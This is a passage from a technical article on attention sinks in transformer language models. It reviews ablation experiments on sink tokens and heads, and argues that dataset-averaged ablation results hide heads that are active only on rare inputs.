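|---|---|
| The model needs the sink token to be there | Delete the token |
| Heads need to attend to it in order to stay quiet | Move the attention elsewhere and leave the value states unchanged |
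| The model uses the vector that heads read from it | Change the sink's value state and leave the attention unchanged |

Xiao and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 13B support the first claim, although replacing the original tokens with line breaks worked almost as well. But deleting a token removes both its key and its value state, so the result cannot show whether the model needed the attention to the token or the vector read from it.

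### Setting the first token's value state to zero

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* changed the vector and left the key alone. After the model had computed the first token's key and value state, the researchers set the value state to zero. They did this either in every head or only in heads with a first-token weight above 0.75. The table gives scores on four of the nine benchmarks and the average over all nine:

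| Model | Heads changed | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | none | 75.4 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | first-token weight above 0.75 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 86.9 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | all | 50.3 | 61.0 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | none | 79.1 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | first-token weight above 0.75 | 79.1 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 81.8 | 67.1 |
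| Qwen3 14B | all | 74.7 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 65.9 |

When the change was limited to heads with strong sinks, the averages stayed the same or rose slightly, so these heads evidently do not depend on the vector they read from the first token. Since they give that token most of their attention, this is good evidence that they use it to keep their output small.

The paper also calls the loss from changing every head negligible, but this isn't true of its own results for the smaller model, Qwen3 8B. That model's average score fell by 6.3 points, and its accuracy on MMLU fell about halfway to the 25 per cent that random guessing would give. The loss in Qwen3 14B was much smaller, although its MMLU accuracy still fell by 4.4 points.

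Most of this damage probably comes from heads with a first-token weight of 0.75 or less. In some of them, the first token's value state may be of ordinary size and serve as a fixed vector that the head adds when needed. These heads are plausibly in the earliest layers, where the first token doesn't yet have its residual-state peak. Repeating the test one layer at a time would locate them. Qwen3 8B's score on GSM8K hardly changed, so the model's dependence on this vector also varies with the task.

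*One Token Is Enough* (2026) supports the view that a sink needs no content. It added an extra sink token to diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In the middle layers, the extra token received a large share of the attention and had a much smaller value norm than the other tokens. It still improved performance in a model trained with the token's value state fixed at zero in every layer.

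### Moving the attention away from the sink

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* describes an experiment on Mistral 7B that took the attention a head gave to sink tokens and spread it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In both layers tested, 0 and 8, this did more harm than zeroing the head.

Zeroing a head removes its whole output, whereas spreading its sink attention over recent tokens keeps its existing attention to ordinary tokens. If spreading is still worse, the unwanted output it adds must do more harm than the head's useful output does good. Suppose a head gives sinks 60 per cent of its attention, and the 64 recent value states are mutually perpendicular and have norm 10. Their average has norm 1.25, so spreading adds 60 per cent of that, an unwanted vector of norm 0.75. Real value states that point partly in the same direction would add a larger one.

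The study does not report the size of the difference in loss, and two layers may not represent the other 30. It also defines sinks broadly, counting the first 64 positions of each stretch of text, line breaks, and any token that takes more than 5 per cent of the attention. Some of the redirected attention may therefore have gone to tokens whose content the head was using.

A second experiment in the same study changed the sink's position. Each model kept a window of recent tokens plus the sink, and read texts of up to a million tokens. With the sink at its true distance, far beyond the length the model was trained on, the loss at a million tokens rose by more than 0.5 in Mistral 7B and more than 1 in Llama 3.1 8B, which multiplies perplexity by at least 1.6 and 2.7 respectively. With the sink at a position within the trained range, the loss stayed flat. Rotary encoding rotates queries and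 keys but not value states, so the sink's value vector was the same in both cases, and the harm must have come from the change in attention.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* weakened the attention in another way, by zeroing the largest coordinate of the sink's key. Attention to the sink fell sharply across layers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text, dropped from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent on one benchmark and from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent on another. The accuracy of SALMONN2+ on the second benchmark fell from 51.7 to 37.8 per cent. The paper concludes that sink keys carry useful information. The result also fits the simpler explanation that heads could no longer keep their outputs small, since zeroing part of the key in a layer doesn't change the sink's value state in that layer.

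Most heads change less sharply than the term "off switch" suggests. Sinks received most of the attention in Mistral 7B, but the median head gave them at least 90 per cent of its attention at only 3.8 per cent of positions. A quarter of the heads did so at more than 22.6 per cent of positions, and another quarter at less than 0.4 per cent. Few heads can therefore be alternating between giving the sink everything and giving it nothing. For most heads in this model, the sink usually reduces the output without shutting it off.

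### Sinks that mark parts of a text

The best-developed argument that sinks carry information concerns sinks at tokens later in the text. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a process called "catch, tag, release". The tokens after a sink attend to it, the head adds the same vector to all of them, and later layers use that vector to recognise them as a group.

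They prove that a two-layer model can use this process to solve a small task, averaging the numbers that follow a separator. Each token has two coordinates, a number and a tag. A number $x$ starts as $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. In the first layer, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to the separator and receives the vector $(0, s)$, so its tag becomes $s-1$. Numbers before the separator cannot attend to it, and their tags become 0. The separator attends to itself, which also brings its tag to 0.

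For the sequence 5, 1, separator, 2, 4, only the 2 and the 4 get large tags. The second layer divides its attention equally between them and outputs 3, the correct average. The separator receives nearly all the attention in the first layer, as a dormant head's sink would, but its value state is large, and the model needs it to solve the task this way.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, where one head in layer 3 had two sinks. When they plotted the attention output along its main directions of variation, the tokens grouped by which sink they attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17. This shows that a trace of the sink persists in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that later layers use it.

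To test whether tags help keep examples apart, researchers compared three ways of compressing the model by half. The model compressed with OATS, which preserves the matrix structure behind the sinks, benefited more from worked examples on MMLU than the models compressed with two methods that do not preserve it. Without examples, all three performed about equally. The gap is consistent with tags helping to keep examples apart, but the compression methods also differ in other ways that could affect learning from examples.

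This account is compatible with the idea of dormant heads. Zhang and colleagues suspect that earlier explanations are right about the first token. They offer their own explanation for sinks that appear later and depend on the text. These later sinks broadcast a vector, much like the sinks Fesser and colleagues found in image models.

### What the first token can carry

Some evidence that sinks carry information comes from removing whole heads. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* zeroed heads of Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time and measured accuracy on questions about videos and their sound. Removing head 3 in layer 15, which had a sink score of 0.76, raised accuracy by 1.4 per cent, while removing head 10 in layer 24, which had a score of 0.78, lowered it by 3.9 per cent. The paper infers that sink value states have functions beyond absorbing attention.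 However, zeroing a head also removes whatever it does with the rest of its attention. If a head attends to the sink at most positions but retrieves an important detail at a few, removing it would also lower accuracy.

An initial start token can attend only to itself, so it normally carries no information about the rest of the input. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, removed this restriction at one layer while the model read the prompt, so the start token could gather information from all the words and image patches. Later tokens could then access this summary throughout the answer.

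Zhu and colleagues tested the change on four models that process images and text, combining it with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The result suggests that later layers can use information placed in the start token, though it doesn't show that an ordinary start token contains any. They also found that the altered token received less attention and the content of the prompt received more, which could account for part of the gain.

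A constant vector can still carry information if heads add it in varying amounts. At position $i$, the first token contributes $a_{i1}v_1$. If $v_1$ has norm 1 and a head gives the token 90 per cent of its attention at one position and 20 per cent at another, the contributions have norms of 0.9 and 0.2. A later layer could use this difference to detect where the head was dormant. Models probably do not rely much on this signal from heads with strong sinks, because removing the vector from those heads in the Qwen3 experiments did not lower average performance. In heads with weaker sinks, the signal may still be one reason the first token's value state matters.

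## How averaging ablation results over a dataset hides conditional function

When researchers average the effect of removing a head over a dataset, the result depends on how often the head is active as well as on what it does when active. If the head is active at a share $p$ of the tokens, the average effect of removing it is

$$\bar\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{active}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{dormant}},$$

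where the two terms on the right contain the average increase in loss at active and at dormant tokens.

Suppose a head is active at 2 per cent of tokens, and removing it raises the loss by 0.30 nats at those tokens and changes nothing elsewhere. The average increase is $0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.006$ nats, which raises perplexity by 0.6 per cent over the dataset, compared with 35 per cent at the active tokens alone. Removing a head that lowers the loss by 0.006 nats at every token would give the same average, so the average doesn't distinguish the two heads.

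Noise can also hide such a small average. Suppose the change in loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across tokens. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the average of 0.006 then has a standard error of about 0.0095, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The 20 active tokens in the same sample average 0.30 with a standard error of 0.067, which is clearly above zero.

### Rare inputs and opposite effects

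A sample can miss a head's trigger. If 1 per cent of texts belong to the domain that activates the head, there is a 37 per cent chance ($0.99^{100}$) that 100 random texts include none of them. A researcher would need 299 texts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the domain makes up 0.1 per cent of texts, a sample of 100 misses it about 90 per cent of the time. A larger sample doesn't help if its source excludes the domain. For example, a head that responds only to French would stay dormant on any number of MMLU questions, because they are in English.

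Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose a quarter of a dataset is code and the rest is prose. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.12 nats on code and lowers it by 0.04 nats on prose, the average change is $0.25 \times 0.12 - 0.75 \times 0.04 = 0$, even though removing the head changes the loss on both kinds of text.

Early work on machine translation found that removing a head can help as well as harm. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English-to-French model, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. Each result is an average over a whole test set, so it cannot reveal a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others. But when Michel and colleagues designed a faster importance score,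 they found that they had to guard against such cancellation:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|.$$

Here $\xi_h$ is a number that multiplies the head's output, and $L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$. The absolute value prevents examples where the head helps from cancelling examples where it hurts. But a head with a high score on 2 per cent of examples and zero on the rest still has a low average. In translation, $L(x)$ covers many words, so opposite effects on different words in a sentence can still cancel.

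### Why mean ablation does not solve the problem

Zeroing a component can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) argues for mean ablation for this reason. In that study, preserving performance with zero ablation required keeping more of the model.

For an active-dormant head, zero ablation can be a better choice than mean ablation. The head adds close to zero when it is dormant, whereas its average output may be a vector that it never produces. Suppose it adds a fixed vector $u$ at a fraction $p$ of tokens and nothing elsewhere. Its average output is $pu$, so mean ablation removes only $(1-p)u$ where the head is active and adds a spurious $pu$ where it is dormant.

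If $p$ is 0.02, mean ablation removes 98 per cent of the output at active tokens and adds very little at the others. It then behaves almost like zero ablation and dilutes the effect just as much. The difference matters more at $p = 0.5$. Assume that the loss grows with the square of the change in the head's output, that all tokens are equally sensitive, and that losing the whole of $u$ costs 0.30 nats. The increases in loss are then:

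| Replacement for the head's output | At active tokens | At dormant tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Average output | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Output from another position, chosen at random | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With either of the last two methods, the loss rises equally at active and dormant tokens. Even a researcher who knew where the head was active and compared the two groups would conclude that it mattered equally at both. Real heads are less extreme because they add different vectors at different tokens. Those vectors partly cancel in the average, which brings mean ablation closer to zero ablation.

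Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between harm from deletion, which removes information the model needs, and harm from spoofing, which inserts information that misleads later layers. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant vector that gives the lowest average loss. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people, where the model must predict which one receives an object. For the median component, the increase in loss was 11 per cent of that from zero ablation and 33 per cent of that from mean ablation. On this task, most of the harm measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing.

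A single constant still cannot represent a head that switches between active and dormant. Under the assumptions of the table above, the best constant is the head's average output. The method also gives the smallest average effect of any replacement that ignores the input, so if zero ablation of a head raises the average loss by 0.006 nats, this method can raise it by at most the same amount.

Mean ablation and optimal constant ablation can still miss the head's effect when the dataset includes only inputs where the head is active. If the head adds the same vector $u$ at all of them, both the average and the best constant equal $u$, so the ablation changes nothing. A better replacement would be the head's average output at its dormant tokens, because that vector is close to zero and later layers already receive it at most positions.

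### The Garbage Attention study

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, conclude from averaged ablations that heads with strong first-token sinks are largely redundant. They gave each head a sink score, the attention weight it places on the first token, while the models answered MMLU questions without worked examples. They then zeroed one head at a time and measured MMLU accuracy.

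In Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, removing a head with a high sink score left accuracy close to its original level. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. These drops were clearest in Gemma, which has only 272 heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama and 1,152 in Qwen3. High scores were concentrated in the deeper layers, where removing a head had almost no effect on average. Llama also had fairly high scores in its early layers, but removing heads there sometimes lowered accuracy.

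This test cannot detect a narrow function. Removing a head that determines the answer to one MMLU question in 500 changes accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Sok and colleagues also used the same benchmark to score the heads and to test them, so a head that is dormant on MMLU will look dispensable even if it matters on other text.

Their pruning experiments reach further. Sok and colleagues permanently removed the heads with the highest sink scores, sparing the first and last layers. The same heads were therefore missing on every input, unlike in the experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who chose them anew for each question. With 12.5 per cent of the heads removed, the scores (out of 100, except for perplexity) changed as follows:

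| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight multiple-choice benchmarks | 64.8 → 64.1 | 67.3 → 66.9 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| MMLU, one of the eight | 59.7 → 59.4 | 65.3 → 63.4 | 70.1 → 69.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.2 → 26.3 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 86.1 → 31.7 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 34.8 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 75.0 → 54.3 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 60.5 → 58.8 | 70.4 → 63.4 | 44.2 → 37.6 |
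| Summarising reports (GovReport) | 27.0 → 14.0 | 30.2 → 23.7 | 30.0 → 23.5 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 10.2 → 11.3 | 7.7 → 11.2 | 17.3 → 19.9 |

The multiple-choice average barely changed in any model, but Qwen3 4B lost 63 per cent of its mathematics score and 28 per cent of its code score. Gemma 3 4B lost a third of its mathematics score but almost none of its code score. Gemma 3 12B held up better, falling from 71.5 to 66.7 in mathematics and from 42.7 to 40.2 in code. Someone who saw only the first two rows would have concluded that the removed heads were useless in all three models.

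One explanation, based on the active-dormant account, is that some heads are dormant on MMLU but active in mathematics. Another is that errors accumulate over a worked solution but not over a single multiple-choice answer. If each token carried a 1 per cent risk of a fatal mistake, only 37 per cent of 100-token solutions would avoid one. Qwen3 4B happened to keep the same share of its mathematics score. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because programs are also long and performance on code fell much less.

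Mathematics performance may also be sensitive to any kind of pruning. Sok and colleagues compared their method with two others, both of which lowered Qwen3 4B's mathematics score even further. Removing heads with small weights reduced it to 1.7, and a method that also considers how strongly the heads' inputs are activated reduced it to 18.8. To test the active-dormant explanation, researchers could measure how much attention the removed heads give the first token while the intact model solves GSM8K problems. If those heads stop concentrating on the first token during these problems, MMLU was the wrong benchmark for judging them.

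Removing the heads raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text from 7.7 to 11.2, which adds about 0.38 nats to the loss on an average token. The model predicts one token at a time in this test, so its errors cannot accumulate. The removed heads therefore contributed something to ordinary prose, at least jointly, even though removing them barely changed multiple-choice accuracy. With 25 per cent of the heads removed, perplexity reached 20.6 and accuracy on MMLU fell to 52.4 per cent.

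Sok and colleagues state in an appendix that individual heads seem to keep the same attention pattern whatever the input, but leave a rigorous check to later work. They did test the effect of text length, and found that attention to the first token fell least in heads with an average sink score of at least 0.8 as texts grew longer. This does not show that heads are stable across domains, and the head in Llama 2 that responds to code is a counterexample to the general claim.

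The same study also removed whole layers with high average sink scores. In Gemma 3 4B, removing four of the 34 layers lowered the multiple-choice average from 64.8 to 58.9. This result is weaker evidence about attention heads because removing a layer also removes its MLP.

### How head importance changes with the dataset

Michel and colleagues suspected in 2019 that their results might hold only for their test sets, so they repeated the single-head removals on a second set from a different domain. They did this for both the translation model and a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The effects on the two sets correlated above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. They took this as a sign that the most important heads are important everywhere. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. Some of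 that is noise, and some may come from heads that matter in only one domain.

Newer evidence comes from Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*. They attached an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 to every head's output and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then trained the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible, once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. If a gate stays open under both pressures, its head helps with the task, and if it stays closed under both, the head interferes. If it follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant. Across four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, the averages were:

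| Task | Heads that help | Irrelevant heads |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

At least 24 per cent of the heads must therefore be irrelevant to syntax but relevant to mathematics. The mathematical texts contain English explanations, formulas and many intermediate steps, which activate more heads. This is to be expected if many heads respond only to particular patterns, and it is consistent with the heavy losses that pruning caused in mathematics.

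A head can be essential or nearly irrelevant to the same task, depending on how the prompt presents it. Nam and colleagues trained gates on the attention heads of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to preserve its ability to infer a word task from examples while disabling its ability to follow a written instruction. They used five tasks for training and tested the gates on a sixth. When the sixth task was to turn singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 per cent to zero with an instruction. The separation was less clean for some other tasks and when the gates were trained to do the reverse.

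Two other studies report differences between datasets without testing whether heads within a single language model change roles. *Task-KV* (2025) finds that the heads whose outputs lie furthest from the centre of their layer differ between tasks, but this comparison is geometric and involves no ablation. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) finds no layer where important heads are consistently concentrated. Training on different tables could produce that result even if every head had a fixed role.

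In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) provide contrary evidence that the same components seem to matter for most prompts and most tasks. They studied circuits, small sets of heads and MLPs responsible for a model's behaviour on a task. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 per cent of components with the largest estimated effect, then kept those selected for at least half of the prompts. These shared components typically made up 78 or 89 per cent of the selection for a single prompt, depending on the method used to estimate effects. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit.

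Much of this consistency comes from MLPs. With one of the two estimation methods, they made up more than 93 per cent of the circuits in both Gemma 2 models, and removing entire MLPs is likely to harm performance on almost any task. The selection rule also excludes a head that is decisive on only 2 per cent of prompts, because it requires a component to be important on half of them. Li and Subramani show that some components are generally important, including a few heads with general-purpose roles in Llama 3.2 3B, but this is compatible with many others mattering only occasionally.

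### A test for conditional heads

A better test finds the inputs where a head is active before measuring what its removal costs. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect similar amounts of text from many domains, such as several programming languages, several natural languages, mathematics, tables and dialogue. Natural proportions would leave too few tokens from the rare ones.
2. Record the head's attention to its sinks and the norm of its output at every token. Count the head as active where it leaves the sink and its output norm exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.
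3. Use half of the texts to work out what the active tokens have in common, and write the trigger down as a rule. Keep the other half for the test.
4. In the second half, pair each token that fits the rule with one that does not and where the head stays on the sink. Match the pair by domain, position and the intact model's loss, because tokens that are hard to predict may react more to any disturbance.
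5. Replace the head's output at the chosen positions with zero or with its average dormant output. Measure the loss there and at the tokens that follow, since later positions may read what the head wrote. Do the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layer as a control.
6. Report how often the head is active and the whole distribution of effects in both groups, including the median, both extremes and the share of tokens where the loss changes by more than, say, 0.1 nats.

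The distribution for the head in the first example would have a large group of tokens near zero and a small group near 0.30, while the distribution for a head that helps slightly everywhere would have a single group near 0.006. Researchers could apply the same procedure to head 25 in Llama 2 to find which tokens in a program make the head active.

Guo and colleagues could make a similar comparison directly in their small transformer because they had chosen its triggers. In a pretrained model, finding the trigger is difficult for several reasons.

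A search through many heads and triggers will turn up some patterns by chance. Writing each pattern down as a rule and testing it on new texts removes most of these. Researchers should also select tokens by the head's activity and never by the change in loss, because choosing the tokens where ablation raised the loss most guarantees a large effect, even for a head that only adds noise.

Other heads may also compensate for the missing one, and results from Nam and colleagues suggest that this is common. In ten runs with different random seeds, 68.5 per cent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B helped with syntax at least once, but only 1.4 per cent did so in all ten. Most heads were needed only when certain others were switched off.

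*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) addresses redundancy in video transformers by removing a random quarter of all heads at once and repeating this 3,000 times. It defines a head's importance as the average loss of performance over the roughly 750 trials in which that head is removed, so each head is tested with many different combinations of other heads missing. Restricting the method to tokens that fit a trigger would address dilution as well. However, a model missing a quarter of its heads may no longer behave much like the original.

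No procedure can find a trigger that is absent from the data. If a head stays dormant on all of 10,000 independently chosen texts, a researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence that it is active on fewer than 0.03 per cent of texts from that source. This bound does not apply to texts from other sources, where the head could respond to a rare script or an unusual file format, so the evidence does not show that the head is useless.

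### When the average is the right measure

Average ablation results help a developer decide whether to remove a head for a given use. If the test data resemble the inputs the model will receive, the average change in loss is the expected change from removing the head. A developer may accept an increase of 0.006 nats in exchange for a smaller model, and that calculation is the same whether the increase is spread evenly or falls on 2 per cent of tokens. Averaging also requires no search for triggers, so it avoids the risk of finding patterns by chance.

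Li and Janson define a component's importance only for a chosen distribution of inputs. By that definition, Sok and colleagues' results support removing high-scoring heads from a model that will answer multiple-choice questions, but not removing the same heads from a version of Qwen3 4B that will solve mathematical problems.

Even for a single use of the model, averaging gives every token equal weight, although some tokens may matter more than others. Suppose a head is active on only 2 per cent of tokens, and those tokens are the doses in medical notes. If ablating the head raises the loss on them by 0.30 nats, the probability of the correct dose is multiplied by about 0.74, so a prediction that was right 90 per cent of the time might be right only 67 per cent of the time. A developer could give those tokens more weight in the average, but only after learning that the head acts on them.
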